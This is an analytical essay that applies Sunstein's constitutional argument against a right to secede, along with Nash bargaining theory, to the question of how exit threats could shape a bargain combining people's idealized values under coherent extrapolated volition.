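# Exit threats as bargaining leverage when idealized values are combined by negotiation

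## Bargaining over idealized values, and what it means to leave

An exit threat is a declared intention to leave a union unless the other members concede something, made to win that concession. Constitutional lawyers know the problem from federations, where a region can demand money or autonomy as a condition of staying. Some writers on artificial intelligence have proposed that an extremely capable AI should act on what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer, and that bargaining should settle the disagreements that remain. A related problem may arise there, because a group's influence in the bargain may depend on what it would get without one, and therefore on what it could gain by leaving.

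### Extrapolated volition and CEV

A person's extrapolated volition, also called their idealized values, is what they would want if they were better informed, more reflective and more self-aware. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a wiki article mainly by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, gives the example of a friend who asks you for orange juice. You find only lemonade in the refrigerator, so you bring that, because you think your friend would have asked for it if they had known what was there. Besides supplying missing facts, which is the easy part, extrapolation accounts for arguments the person has not yet heard and for self-knowledge they lack. For example, someone who campaigns against green shoes on principle might stop if they discovered that their real motive was bitterness toward the people who wear them.

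Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, proposed that an advanced AI act on what the extrapolated volitions of humankind would agree on. Coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, was meant as a starting procedure, which could replace itself with whatever arrangement people would prefer under their idealized values. One stated aim was to avoid giving people alive today a motive to fight over the AI's first instructions. In Arbital's account of how this might work, Alice may suspect that her idealized values differ from Bob's. But as long as nobody has computed either, she has little argument to offer Carol and Dennis for running hers alone, and extrapolating everybody is the obvious option for the four of them to agree on.

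It covers every living human, including small children and tribes that have never heard of AI. Animals, the dead and any aliens have no extrapolated vote, though their interests count to the extent that living people would care about them under their idealized values. Arbital includes the powerless because ignoring them would be unkind, their relatives might object, and a simple boundary is easier to agree on. It leaves out distant aliens partly because "they aren't here to protest and withdraw political support". The ability to withdraw therefore helps determine who gets a vote, before any bargaining begins.

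"Coherent" means that many people's extrapolated volitions strongly agree, without strong opposition. The strength and clarity of preferences matter as well as the number of people who hold them. In Yudkowsky's example, a weak and confused preference held by 60% of humanity might lose to a strong and clear one held by 10%. Under the 2004 paper's proposal, preventing a narrow class of futures also takes less consensus than bringing one about. Arbital's first answer to disagreement is that the AI should not intervene where people's idealized values do not converge. For example, the AI would protect people from a runaway machine because nearly everyone would want that, but it would not interfere with their pizza toppings because they would go on disagreeing about those.

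This works for pizza but not for a valley that some people want as a hunting ground and others as a sanctuary, because doing nothing also favors one side. Even an AI that created enormous wealth might not end such conflicts. An unsigned comment under the Arbital article grants that wealth could do so for people who only want happy, ordinary lives, but points out that many people also care about what happens in the wider world, and that acting on any one of those wishes takes resources that another could have used. Someone still has to supply a rule for combining many people's idealized values into a single set of aims, the aggregate.

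### A parliament of delegates

One candidate is the parliamentary model. Nick Bostrom suggested it in 2006 and developed it with Toby Ord, both then philosophers at Oxford, for a different purpose, which was to help one person who is unsure which moral theory is right. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) describes an imaginary parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to the person's confidence in that theory. The delegates negotiate, then vote, and the person does what the parliament decides.

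Negotiation distinguishes the model from simply following the theory one finds most likely. *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty*, an online discussion that reprints Bostrom's 2009 summary, describes someone with 90% confidence in egoism and 10% in total utilitarianism, the view that one should produce as much well-being as possible. The parliament would mostly serve the person's own interests. But the utilitarian delegates could give up their influence on everything else in return for getting their way on the issue they think most important, and the person might end up living selfishly while donating part of their income to research on existential risks.

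Newberry and Ord favor deciding each vote by lottery, with each option's chance of winning equal to its share of the votes. Before the vote, delegates may trade votes between motions, introduce new options or settle on a compromise. A bloc with 51% of the seats then has a reason to deal with the other 49%, because without a deal it has only a 51% chance of winning. In Bostrom's earlier version, the delegates bargain as though a lottery will decide, but the option with the most votes always wins.

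Arbital applies the model to people rather than theories. A minority that cares intensely about animals could use most of its influence to protect them and give way on other questions. Since few people would gain much from hurting animals in a world of plenty, the minority should usually succeed. The article does not say how the delegates would negotiate, and Bostrom's 2009 remarks also leave this partly open. They say that the imaginary parliamentarians should not engage in blackmail, but that he and Ord had no full specification of what this rules out. A full specification would have to settle, among other things, whether a threat to leave counts as blackmail.

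### What a bargaining problem contains

Game theorists describe a negotiation using a few basic concepts. The feasible outcomes are everything the parties could bring about together. The disagreement point, which some writers call the baseline, default or fallback, is the set of payoffs that a bargaining rule assigns to the parties if they reach no agreement. The surplus is what agreement produces beyond the sum of those payoffs.

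Suppose North and South form a union that produces 100 units of income a year. Alone, North would have 40 and South 30. If failed talks mean separation, these are the disagreement payoffs, and the surplus is the remaining 30. Both regions do at least as well in the union as alone if North gets at least 40 and South at least 30. Now suppose a neighboring country offers North a trade treaty that takes effect only if North becomes independent, which raises what North would have alone to 55. The union still produces 100, and North contributes no more to it than before, but the surplus shrinks to 15 and North can now turn down any share below 55. The treaty therefore strengthens North's bargaining position, though calculating exact shares requires a formal bargaining rule.

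Losses of income are easy to add across groups, but idealized values have no agreed common unit, so one can't simply add up what a devout group and a secular group would each lose if talks failed. One can still ask whether each group finds an outcome better than the disagreement point, and several bargaining rules need only that kind of comparison within each group.

Choosing the disagreement point is harder, since an imaginary parliament has no natural one. Participants in the *Polymath-style attack* thread suggested a lottery over the theories' favorite options, the outcome each theory considers worst, and the conduct of an ordinary, fairly decent person. Applied to people, the lottery becomes the random-dictator baseline, in which one randomly chosen party decides everything. In a note added to the Arbital article in 2023, Yudkowsky rejected that baseline because it gives power to people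 who sincerely want terrible outcomes for others. These candidates all differ from a group's exit payoff, which is what the group would get if it left. The disagreement point matches the exit payoff only if the bargaining rule or actual circumstances make departure the consequence of failing to agree.

### Rights, payoffs and threats

Arguments about secession often fail to distinguish a right, a payoff and a threat. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes secession in the classic sense as a group's attempt to create a new state in part of an existing state's territory, leaving the original state in reduced form. A right to leave is a rule that permits this. *Constitutionalism and Secession* (Sunstein 1991) notes that the Soviet constitution contained such a right and the American constitution does not. An exit payoff is how well the group would fare after leaving. A poor, landlocked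 region may have a right to secede that is worth almost nothing to it, while a rich region with a good port may have a high exit payoff and no right to leave. A right can raise the payoff, because a group usually fares better after a lawful and peaceful departure than after a contested one.

A group can threaten to leave without having a formal right to do so. *Small States and Constitution Making* attributes the small states' success in winning equal representation in the Senate at the Philadelphia Convention partly to the credibility of their threats not to ratify the constitution on the large states' terms. Those states were threatening to stay out of a new union rather than leave an existing one, but this put the same kind of pressure on the large states. Conversely, a group with both a right to leave and a high exit payoff may never mention either, and the others may still give way because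 they know how well it would do by leaving.

Not every announcement of departure is a threat, either. Some are warnings, which tell the others what the speaker would do anyway, for its own reasons. In the example of North before the treaty offer, 40 units are available to it outside the union. If North receives 35 inside, it gains by leaving, and saying so gives South useful information. If North receives 45 and announces that it will secede unless it gets 60, it is threatening an act that would leave it 5 units worse off, and the announcement makes sense only as a way to extract the concession. One announcement can be both a warning and a threat. If North receives 35 and demands 60, it is giving a warning about the first 5 units of the increase and making a threat for the other 20. An outsider who does not know North's exit payoff cannot tell where the warning ends and the threat begins,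 and North has a strong incentive to overstate that payoff.

"Leaving" has a less clear meaning for an aggregate of idealized values than for a federation. It could mean that real people and governments withdraw their support from an AI project, or start a rival one, before any AI has extrapolated anyone's values. It could also mean that a delegate in the imagined negotiation refuses every deal and takes whatever the disagreement point assigns, or that a group asks for a part of the world where only its own idealized values apply. Yudkowsky considered a version of this third arrangement in 2004, in which every individual's volition would be extrapolated separately from the start. He rejected it as a "one-way hatch" because a collective procedure can later decide to let people go their own ways, but separate individuals would have no procedure for correcting a mistake in the rules that divided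 them.

Geography, trade and armies largely determine what a seceding region can expect. In an imagined negotiation, by contrast, the designers decide what happens to anyone who refuses to agree, and could in principle make that outcome generous or harsh. They don't have this control over what people can do outside the negotiation before the AI runs.

### The leverage claim and the deliberation claim

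Sunstein held that a constitution should not grant a right to secede, because such a right invites strategic threats and weakens deliberation. Leventoglu and Vanberg dispute this view but report that it is the usual one among scholars, who fear that secession clauses encourage "threat bargaining" and reduce incentives to compromise. The worry combines two claims that need different evidence. The leverage claim is that exit rights give a group influence unrelated to the merit of its position, and the deliberation claim is that they make the members' joint reasoning worse.

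Either could be true without the other. North's treaty offer would improve its bargaining position even if every negotiator were honest, patient and open to argument. If a region expects to leave within ten years, it and the others might stop listening to each other, even if no one wins any concessions.

In *Arguing and Bargaining in Two Constituent Assemblies* (2000), the political theorist Jon Elster distinguishes arguing from bargaining. *Argumentative hypocrisy and constituent debates* summarizes the difference: arguments are judged by their validity, while bargaining works through threats and promises, which are judged by their credibility. An easy exit might shift a discussion from arguing toward bargaining, so that members ask whether a speaker would really leave instead of whether the speaker is right. That shift could undermine CEV, because Yudkowsky's 2004 formula extrapolates people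 as they would be if they "had grown up farther together", and so relies on people influencing one another's views.

People discussing CEV have already made the leverage claim, without any reference to secession. In the comments on *Moral Alignment*, an essay proposing that AI serve all sentient beings, one participant defends limiting CEV to humans because humans are the coalition that controls what future AI will care about, calling it "a question of power" and of whom one has to coordinate with. Another replies that a bargain on that basis would probably leave heads of state and employees of AI companies drastically overrepresented. The first answers that equal weight for every living person is the simplest point on which rivals could converge, and that a simple rule matters more than an ideal one when the alternative is a race to build the AI first. The second still thinks an ad hoc deal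 among a few powerful people is far more likely.

The unsigned commenter on Arbital raises the same point in support of the opposing view, asking why, if the purpose of CEV is to keep people from fighting, it should not give each person enough influence to remove any incentive to defect. Equal weights would sharply cut the influence of almost every researcher, investor and regulator involved, and those are the people best placed to obstruct the project. Under the commenter's approach, what each person could get by leaving would determine at least the minimum share they received. The two sides disagree about whether that is a defect or a necessary concession to keep the peace. The leverage claim as stated does not settle this, because it is only a claim that the influence would not come from the merit of anyone's values.

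No published work appears to apply the legal argument about secession to CEV. The two literatures developed separately, one in constitutional law and the other in moral philosophy and game theory. *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (2024) applies formal bargaining theory to the parliamentary model, but its bargainers are moral theories within one person, which cannot secede. Applying Sunstein's argument to an aggregate is therefore an inference. It requires a rule that bases each group's share partly on what the group could get by leaving. The part of the argument about threats also requires idealized negotiators to behave enough like regional politicians, who bluff, misjudge one another and try to impress voters.

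## The constitutional argument against a right to secede

In 1991 Sunstein, an American constitutional lawyer, advised against writing a right to secede into a constitution. Several East European countries were drafting constitutions at the time, and people were arguing about secession in Yugoslavia, the Soviet Union and Czechoslovakia. A draft of the Slovak constitution already contained a right to leave. Sunstein's argument was only about what founders should put in a constitution. He thought that regions often have a strong moral case for leaving, and that a government faced with such a case should not send its army to stop them.

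### Constitutions as precommitments

A precommitment is a choice that deliberately restricts one's own later choices. Someone who expects to be tempted to spend their savings may lock them in an account that pays out nothing before retirement. Sunstein describes constitutions as precommitments by whole societies, made to settle some fundamental questions so that ordinary politics does not have to reopen them. He stresses that such restrictions can enable as well as constrain. A parliament that had to renegotiate its voting rules before every vote, for example, would pass very few laws.

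Whether the country will go on existing seems like a good question to settle by precommitment, but founders could precommit either to forbidding secession or to allowing it. A secession clause binds the national majority to let a region go, even when the majority might be tempted to use force. To show that founders should prefer one commitment to the other, Sunstein has to show how a right to leave would affect everyday politics.

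### How exit enters unrelated decisions

A right to secede can affect decisions that have nothing to do with secession, such as whether to tax tobacco. Suppose a national parliament is considering such a tax, and one region grows most of the tobacco and has the country's best port. If the region cannot leave, its representatives can argue that the tax is unfair to farmers, ask for compensation, and look for allies, but they may still lose the vote. If the region has a right to secede, the other representatives must also consider whether the tax is worth the risk of losing the port. The tax is then less likely to pass, even though tobacco's effects on health are the same in both cases.

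The region can bargain over more than tobacco. As long as the others badly want to keep the port, it can ask for a larger share of the education budget or a veto over foreign policy in return for staying. The right to leave therefore makes exit relevant to every decision that matters much to any region, and lets a region with hard-to-replace resources hold out for gains on matters unrelated to those resources. Sunstein calls such considerations "irrelevant and illegitimate". In the extreme case, the region has a veto over majority rule that the constitution does not provide for.

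Linking unrelated matters can't be the whole objection, though. Legislators without any exit right trade votes all the time, and the parliamentary model of moral uncertainty depends on delegates doing the same. If two delegates fail to agree on a trade, each still has the votes they started with. But if a region's demand is refused and it carries out its threat to secede, the others lose something they had before it made the demand. They may therefore make concessions just to avoid that loss, without getting anything new.

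Critics of the word "blackmail" also have a reasonable point here. Calling a concession undeserved assumes that the earlier distribution was fair, and a region that has long paid more than it received may see its demand as a correction. The leverage claim still holds, because a threat to leave strengthens fair and unfair demands alike. How much a region can extract depends on how much the others would lose if it left.

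Sunstein concedes that a threat to secede matters only if it is credible. This makes the problem smaller, since many regions would obviously be worse off alone. It also makes the problem more uneven, because a rich region gains much more from a secession clause than a poor one. In *Theories of the Right of Secession* (2021), Lluís Pérez-Lozano, a political theorist in Barcelona, cites the slave states before the American Civil War as a case where privileged minorities could use a right to leave to undermine the rights of others.

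### The waiver as a way out of a shared problem

Sunstein argues that despite these advantages, regions may all do better by jointly giving up the right to secede, because each gains from its own right but is exposed to everyone else's. He compares this to the solution of a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party has a reason to act in a way that leaves them all worse off.

Suppose North and South would each receive 50 of their union's 100 units if neither had the right to leave. A region with that right can extract 10 units from the other by threatening to use it. Each right also lowers each region's payoff by 6 units, because it stalls legislation and deters investment. Assume for now that each region believes the other's threats. Each cell gives North's payoff first.

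| | South waives its right | South keeps its right |
|---|---|---|
| **North waives its right** | 50, 50 | 34, 54 |
| **North keeps its right** | 54, 34 | 38, 38 |

North does better by keeping its right to secede whether South waives its own (54 instead of 50) or keeps it (38 instead of 34). The same is true for South, so both keep the right and get 38 each, when they could have had 50 each by waiving it. Neither will give up the right alone, but both should welcome a constitution under which all members give it up at once. Sunstein can therefore recommend this waiver of exit even to regions that would like to have the right for themselves.

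The result depends on the regions being roughly equal. Suppose everyone knows that South would do terribly alone, so its right to secede wins no concessions and causes no losses. North then receives 54 if it keeps its own right, whatever South does, and 50 under a general waiver, so it has no reason to sign. South, which would rise from 34 to 50, could give North 8 units to sign. North would end up with 58 and South with 42, so both would be better off than without the waiver. But North would then have used its ability to leave to get favorable terms for giving up the right. A waiver removes the leverage only if the parties agree to it before they know who would have the advantage, or if someone else imposes it.

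Founders are sometimes in that position. If North and South each think they are equally likely to become the strong region, keeping the rights gives each an expected payoff of 44, the average of 54 and 34, while waiving them gives each 50. Arbital's argument for extrapolating everyone relies on similar ignorance, since nobody has yet computed whose idealized values would come out ahead. Both arguments weaken if some parties already have a good guess about the outcome.

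Sunstein also compares secession with divorce. If a marriage is hard to leave, the spouses have more reason to adapt to each other and less reason to treat every quarrel as a possible ending. Easy divorce may discourage them from shared projects that would benefit them only if they stayed together. But barriers to divorce also keep people in marriages where one spouse mistreats the other, and the spouse with less power may have the greatest need to be able to leave. Levy (2025), in *Right to a Referendum, or Duty to Deliberate?*, cites the philosopher David Gauthier, who draws the opposite lesson from marriage, that spouses who have made a contract remain free to dissolve it, at least after a period of deliberation. Unlike spouses, who make their own promises, most citizens inherit a constitution that other people accepted. Levy raises this issue about Catalonia, whose voters endorsed the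 Spanish constitution in 1978, when leaving Franco's dictatorship behind may have mattered more to them than the terms of the union.

### Where Sunstein relaxes the argument

Sunstein accepts that a union may not form at all without a right to leave. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Secession* explains that independent or partly independent territories may not know how a new union will treat them, and may refuse to join without a way out. The encyclopedia's *Notes to Secession* suggests that this may have been why Ethiopia's transitional government put a right to secede in its charter and later in the constitution.

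Uncertainty therefore gives the founders a reason to waive the right to leave if they mainly wonder which of them will be strong enough to make threats, but a reason to keep it if they mainly fear that the union will exploit them. The waiver in the table above looks attractive partly because of the assumption that a region without a right to leave still gets 50. A region that expects to get only 25 under a hostile majority would rather keep its right and accept 38, even if the other region keeps its right too.

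Sunstein also exempts loose confederations, where the members keep most of their powers. A confederation that does little besides run a customs union makes few everyday decisions that a member could block by threatening to leave, and its members don't rely heavily on a common government. The argument is stronger when a union takes on more tasks, because each member then depends more on the others staying.

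He also treats the emigration of individuals differently from the secession of a group. An emigrant takes some skills and perhaps some savings, while a seceding region takes territory, with its mines, harbors and roads, and usually some residents who wanted to stay. One person's threat to move abroad will almost never change a vote on a tobacco tax, because the loss to the country would be so small. A right to emigrate therefore protects people from a bad government without giving most of them much power over their fellow citizens.

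The distinction has exceptions because it depends on how much a departure harms the others. If the owner of a country's only large company threatens to move it abroad, the government may well change its tax laws. A thinly populated region with nothing the others want would have little more leverage than a single emigrant. Thousands of people who leave separately can also put great pressure on a government, but none of them can promise that the rest will stay in exchange for a concession, whereas a region with its own government can promise to stay.

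### What exit does to deliberation

Sunstein lists blackmail and exploitation alongside weaker deliberation as harms, without treating them as separate claims. The concern about deliberation draws on a view of what constitutions are for. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sunstein wants political institutions to push citizens toward arguing about principles in public, with as little strategic bargaining as possible. He borrows from the economist Albert Hirschman, who studied how people respond to decline in a firm or state by leaving or by speaking up. If discontented minorities can leave, they may not bother with the slow work of persuading others.

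A right to secede would also raise the stakes of ordinary decisions. A dispute about the language of road signs would be harder to settle if either answer could break up the country. People who would otherwise accept a defeat, expecting to win on something else next year, would have a reason to treat it as a test of whether they belong in the country.

A constitutional right to secede can also inflame feelings, and Sunstein expects it to increase ethnic and factional struggle. One likely reason is that regional leaders can't make a threat to secede credible unless their own voters seem ready to support it, which gives them an incentive to keep resentment alive. Leaders elsewhere can gain votes by refusing to give in. After a few years, both populations may want a break that their leaders first raised as a bargaining move.

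A right to secede can discourage long-term planning even without threats or resentment. Suppose South could contribute 20 units toward a canal through North that would eventually bring South 30. If South thinks there is a 40% chance that North will secede first and close the canal, the expected return is only 18, so South will not contribute, even though the canal would be worth building if North were certain to stay. This can happen even if North is sincere in saying that it hasn't decided whether to leave.

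These mechanisms are plausible, but Sunstein supports them mostly by arguing from incentives, and denying a right to secede can also create incentives with the opposite effect. A majority that knows a minority can't leave has less reason to listen to it. Similarly, in the canal example, North may hesitate to let South build on its land if it can't escape a later government that abuses the arrangement. Whether exit improves or damages discussion probably depends on how secure each side already feels, but the claim that exit threats give leverage doesn't depend on which effect exit has.

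### Protection against oppression

Sunstein regards deterrence as the main argument for a right to secede. A government that knows a region can leave has a reason not to discriminate against its people, and they have a remedy if it does. He answers that other means can usually achieve the same thing more directly. An enforceable ban on discrimination, for instance, protects a region that suffers from it and gives nothing extra to a region that doesn't. A secession right is less precise because its strength depends only on a region's prospects, so it might give little protection to a poor region that is treated badly and a great deal of influence to a rich one that is treated well.

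If direct protections fail, Sunstein prefers a negotiated separation, or a right of revolution that no constitution spells out. The parties need not negotiate from nothing. Tushnet (2025), in *E Uno Plures*, points out that they can model many of the terms on existing treaties between countries and trade concessions across topics, for example to protect minorities in the seceding territory.

Neither alternative eliminates exit threats. A region can threaten a revolution, or threaten to make the country ungovernable unless the others negotiate. Sunstein has to argue that these routes are so difficult or damaging that a region will rarely threaten them without a serious grievance. That is reasonable for revolutions, since few people would start one over a grievance as small as a tobacco tax, but it is less clear for separation by agreement. If everyone expects the government to agree eventually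 because it won't use force, the region already has much of what a formal right would give it. Sunstein advises against military action when secession is morally justified, and this would have the same effect, at least for regions that can convince others that their case is justified.

According to the encyclopedia's notes, Sunstein also does not distinguish between a constitution with an explicit right to secede and one that allows secession only through amendment. Many constitutions can be amended on almost any subject, so a country could follow his advice to omit the clause and still have a lawful way for a region to leave. But the other members would usually have to consent, which would give the region much less leverage over them.

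### Qualified rights

A constitution could also grant a right to secede but make it hard to use. Sunstein discusses such qualified rights in the third part of his article. He thinks they are better than a general right to secede but worse than having all members waive the right. The philosopher Allen Buchanan wrongly claimed in 1991 that Sunstein had not considered this possibility, and the encyclopedia repeats the criticism. So the two disagree about how much danger remains once a constitution restricts the right, and about whether that danger is worth accepting.

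Buchanan uses the procedure for amending the American constitution as a model, which requires large majorities in Congress and among the states. A secession clause could likewise require a supermajority (more than a simple majority of votes), a waiting period, or both. Ethiopia's clause requires two supermajorities and a waiting period.

Suppose that North would be 5 units a year better off outside the union, and that getting through such a procedure would cost it 20 units in campaigns, legal preparation and lost investment. If it threatens to leave over a single year's budget, others have little reason to believe it, because leaving would cost far more than the sum in dispute. If the advantage lasts, North recovers the cost in four years. The hurdles therefore filter out many threats that depend on a passing mood or a minor quarrel. But they don't distinguish a lasting grievance from a lasting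 advantage, so a region with a rich oil field can clear them as easily as one that the government mistreats, and perhaps more easily, since it can better afford the cost.

Waiting periods and high thresholds may also affect deliberation in opposing ways. A waiting period gives people time to reconsider, while a high threshold gives leaders a reason to campaign harder and longer. Investors and neighbors face uncertainty throughout.

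A constitution could instead restrict the right to regions that have suffered serious injustice. Philosophers call this a remedial right, as opposed to a primary right, which requires no grievance. Remedial theories differ on which injustices count, but they usually include large-scale human rights violations and the unjust seizure of territory, and some add the breaking of agreements on self-government. According to the encyclopedia, such rules create good incentives, since a government can make itself immune to lawful secession by behaving justly. This restriction would stop North from using its oil field as bargaining leverage, provided that someone trustworthy decides whether North has been wronged.

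Levy thinks that a purely remedial rule can also create bad incentives, because a group that can leave only while it suffers injustice may have a reason to reject improvements. During Australia's referendum campaign on the Voice, a proposed Indigenous advisory body, some Indigenous people worried that accepting it would rule out stronger forms of sovereignty. Buchanan had a similar worry about primary rights, that a state may refuse to create self-governing regions if each one could later vote to leave.

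Pérez-Lozano asks who would judge. A court can apply a short list of extreme injustices fairly easily, but such a list leaves out the long-running disputes over language, money and self-government that most secession movements in democracies are about. Adding failure to recognize a region's identity to the list makes almost every case debatable and gives the judge enormous power. The region may see a national court as biased, and everyone else may see a regional court as biased.

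In 1998 the Supreme Court of Canada described another kind of qualified right in an advisory opinion about Quebec. It held that the province could not secede on its own authority, but that if a clear majority of Quebecers voted for secession on a clear question, Quebec and the rest of Canada would have to negotiate in good faith. The opinion did not settle what a clear majority was, or what would happen if the negotiations failed. It comes close to Sunstein's preferred remedy of a negotiated agreement, but it also lets the region force the others to negotiate.

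### The replies from philosophy

Most of the philosophers who answered Sunstein accept that exit can give a region leverage. They reject his conclusion on other grounds, often by comparing a regulated right to secede with the disorder of secession disputes that have no rules.

Weinstock (2000), in *Toward a Proceduralist Theory of Secession*, argues that the law should permit a group to secede once it has met suitable procedural requirements, whatever its grounds. He rejects the view that other countries should refuse to recognize a secession that makes things worse by some moral standard. Voters can also elect a government that makes things worse by that standard, yet nobody thinks other countries should withdraw recognition over it, and Weinstock sees no good reason to treat the two cases differently. In a note he adds that an otherwise just state with several nations might commit an injustice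 by leaving a secession clause out of its constitution.

None of this contradicts the leverage claim, and it makes the design of the hurdles more important. If no one may ask why a region wants to leave, a rich region's bid to stop sharing its income gets the same treatment as a bid to escape persecution. Weinstock's note does challenge Sunstein's assumption that a constitution lacks the clause by default and that those who want to add it must justify doing so. If omitting the clause can be unjust, the two sides share the burden of justification more evenly.

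Weinstock defended the legal right at greater length in *Constitutionalizing the right to secede* (2001). Sunstein replied the same year, still opposing a constitutional right. Wayne Norman, in a 2003 chapter on "domesticating" secession, went further than Buchanan and argued that bringing secession conflicts under the constitution has significant advantages. Hilliard Aronovitch, writing about Canada in 2006, agreed with Sunstein's conclusion. The dispute is partly about what would happen without a clause. If a country has no secessionist movement, adding a clause may create a temptation that did not exist before. Where a large movement is already holding referendums, the threats exist anyway, and a procedure might at least make clear what a vote would mean.

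Pérez-Lozano comes closer to challenging the deliberation claim. He works in the republican tradition, which defines freedom as protection from other people's arbitrary power. Republicans have always worried about factions capturing the state, whether through blackmail by a minority that can leave or through a permanent majority that can outvote the same minority on every question that matters to it. A national majority could democratically stop public schools from teaching a minority's language. Basic rights would remain intact and courts might not object, but the minority would have no way to make the majority consider its interests.

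A defender of Sunstein could reply that citizens should settle such matters by public argument, where claims that serve the common good win and merely factional ones fail. On this view, a right to leave would undermine the process. Pérez-Lozano shares this ideal but says democracies often don't work that way. He argues that factions begin to give each other reasons only when neither can impose its will. If so, some exit leverage could improve deliberation by making the majority listen. The argument shows that deliberation may already be weak in a union without exit rights, but not that adding a right would improve it. Showing that would take evidence from countries that have tried it.

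In *An Imperfect Firewall* (2021), Pérez-Lozano applies this to Quebec and praises the Canadian court for letting neither side act alone. He argues that Quebec can't easily blackmail the rest of Canada because it can't leave without negotiating, and that the rest of Canada can't simply dismiss Quebec's demands because it has to negotiate after a clear vote. His own example makes the first claim less certain. During Quebec's referendum campaigns of 1980 and 1995, the prime ministers Pierre Trudeau and Jean Chrétien made vague promises of a renewed Canada, though both opposed special powers for Quebec. Pérez-Lozano thinks they would not have made these promises without the threat of Quebec leaving. A right that protects a permanent minority by making such promises necessary gives that minority leverage. Negotiation limits this leverage, but he is still defending a moderate amount of what Sunstein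 wanted to remove.

He also admits that the court put nobody in charge of judging the process. Canada's parliament claimed that role in 2000, and Quebec's legislature soon claimed it for Quebec. In *Theories of the Right of Secession*, he proposes more generally that either side should act unilaterally only as a last resort. A region could leave on its own authority only if the state had committed specific wrongs, and the state could suppress or ignore a demand for secession only if the region had. Otherwise, they would have to negotiate.

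Levy offers the most detailed answer to the problem of deliberation, though without discussing Sunstein. He argues that neither side in a secession dispute can settle it by naming one value, such as democracy or stability, as the true foundation of the constitution, because the foundation is what they disagree about. He therefore proposes a duty to deliberate, with different requirements at each stage:

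- While a movement is gathering support, the state must not suppress it, and its leaders must not coerce people in their own group who disagree.
- A randomly selected assembly of citizens then studies the question and decides whether to hold a referendum. It hears from outsiders, but only members of the group seeking autonomy vote.
- If a referendum follows, voters receive balanced information. The rules might require 55% support, or two successful votes some time apart.
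- After a clear vote to leave, the sides negotiate with trained facilitators, partly behind closed doors so that nobody has to perform for the public. If they can't agree, an independent umpire decides.

Neither side should benefit from breaking these rules. If the government refuses to negotiate in good faith, the group may be free to leave on its own authority, and if the group's leaders obstruct the talks, the process should stop. Levy expects the assembly to filter out movements driven mainly by regional elites, because politicians tend to hold more extreme and fixed positions than ordinary citizens.

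This is a good answer to the charge that people can't discuss secession reasonably. But Sunstein also worried about how the possibility of secession affects debates about taxes, schools and canals when no formal process is under way. An assembly that meets after a movement has grown does little to address that effect. The movement's leaders might even use the prospect of an assembly as a threat.

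Levy's umpire bears more directly on leverage. If failed talks lead to separation, North's trade treaty with its neighbor strengthens its bargaining position. If an umpire decides instead, the disagreement point is the award that North and South expect, and the treaty helps North only to the extent that the umpire takes it into account. Levy accepts that powerful parties in particular may be unlikely to submit to such a procedure, though he notes that some referendums have already followed careful deliberative designs. A region that can refuse the umpire and still leave will compare any award with what it could get on its own.

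## Bargaining theory: how an exit payoff becomes a share

How much a region can gain by threatening to leave depends on how its exit payoff enters the bargain, which game theorists model in two main ways. In one model, each unit the region could get elsewhere adds half a unit to its share of the union. In the other, most exit payoffs have no effect, because everyone knows the region would do worse by leaving. Both models assume rational, well-informed bargainers, so they may fit an imagined negotiation among idealized values better than one among regional politicians.

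### The Nash bargaining solution

In *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), the mathematician John Nash asked what two people should expect to gain from a chance to cooperate. He assumed that they are rational, equally skilled at bargaining and fully aware of each other's preferences. He did not model their offers, but looked for a rule that meets four conditions:

- No other feasible outcome would be better for both people.
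- If the two are in identical positions, they gain equally.
- If they would choose a certain outcome from a long list of options, they would still choose it after losing some of the other options.
- The outcome does not depend on the units in which one measures either person's satisfaction.

Only the Nash bargaining solution meets all four. It selects the outcome that maximizes the product of the parties' gains over the disagreement point. In Nash's example, Bill and Jack have no money and swap belongings. Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat in exchange for a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 on his own scale of satisfaction and Jack gains 5 on his, so the product is 60, and no other swap has a higher one. The scales are arbitrary, so these numbers don't show that Bill gained more than Jack. If all of Jack's numbers were twice as high, every product would double and the same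 swap would still have the largest. The rule can therefore, in principle, handle idealized values that have no common unit.

The calculation becomes simple when the parties are dividing something that they can split freely. Suppose groups A and B can produce 100 units together, and each of them values every unit equally. If they fail to agree, A gets dA and B gets dB. If they agree that A receives x, B receives 100 − x, and the product of their gains is

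(x − dA) × (100 − x − dB).

The two factors always add up to the surplus, 100 − dA − dB. When two numbers have a fixed sum, their product is largest if they are equal, so A and B gain the same amount. Setting x − dA equal to 100 − x − dB gives A's share:

x = 50 + (dA − dB)/2.

If A would get 40 without an agreement and B would get 10, an agreement worth 100 creates a surplus of 50. Each gains 25, so A receives 65 and B receives 35. The economist Rasmusen's intuition for splitting the gains equally is that whoever has the bigger share loses more from a breakdown and so has less reason to be tough.

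The formula also applies to North and South, the simplest case of the leverage claim. North's share rises from 55 to 62.5 when its neighbor offers the trade treaty, so South loses 7.5 units a year because of a treaty that never takes effect.

Only the difference between the two disagreement payoffs affects the division. A and B receive 50 each whether they would each get 40 alone or nothing. Leverage therefore comes from having better prospects without a deal than the other side has. A right to leave that helped all regions equally would not shift income between them under this rule, but it could still cause the delays and lost investment that worried Sunstein.

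The rate of half a unit of share per unit of exit payoff also depends on each group valuing every unit equally. Suppose instead that B's satisfaction rises with the square root of what it receives, so the first few units matter much more to it than the last few. If both would get nothing without an agreement, the product of the gains is largest when A receives about 67, or two thirds of the total. A gets this larger share without any advantage outside the union, because B is more anxious to avoid ending up with nothing. A group whose idealized values mostly concern securing some minimum could do badly under the Nash solution for the same reason.

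### Why it pays to threaten harm

According to the formula, A gains as much from reducing B's disagreement payoff by one unit as from raising its own by one. Suppose that if the talks fail, A can give up 5 units of its own payoff to cut B's by 10, perhaps by closing a railway that B depends on. The disagreement point moves from (40, 10) to (35, 0), and A's share rises from 65 to 67.5. A never gives up the 5 units or closes the railway, because the two sides reach an agreement.

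In general, a threat that would lower A's exit payoff by c and B's by h changes A's share by (h − c)/2, so A gains whenever the threat would hurt B more than A. Because A can get a better deal by making its own exit payoff worse, a measure of how well a group would do alone can underestimate its leverage.

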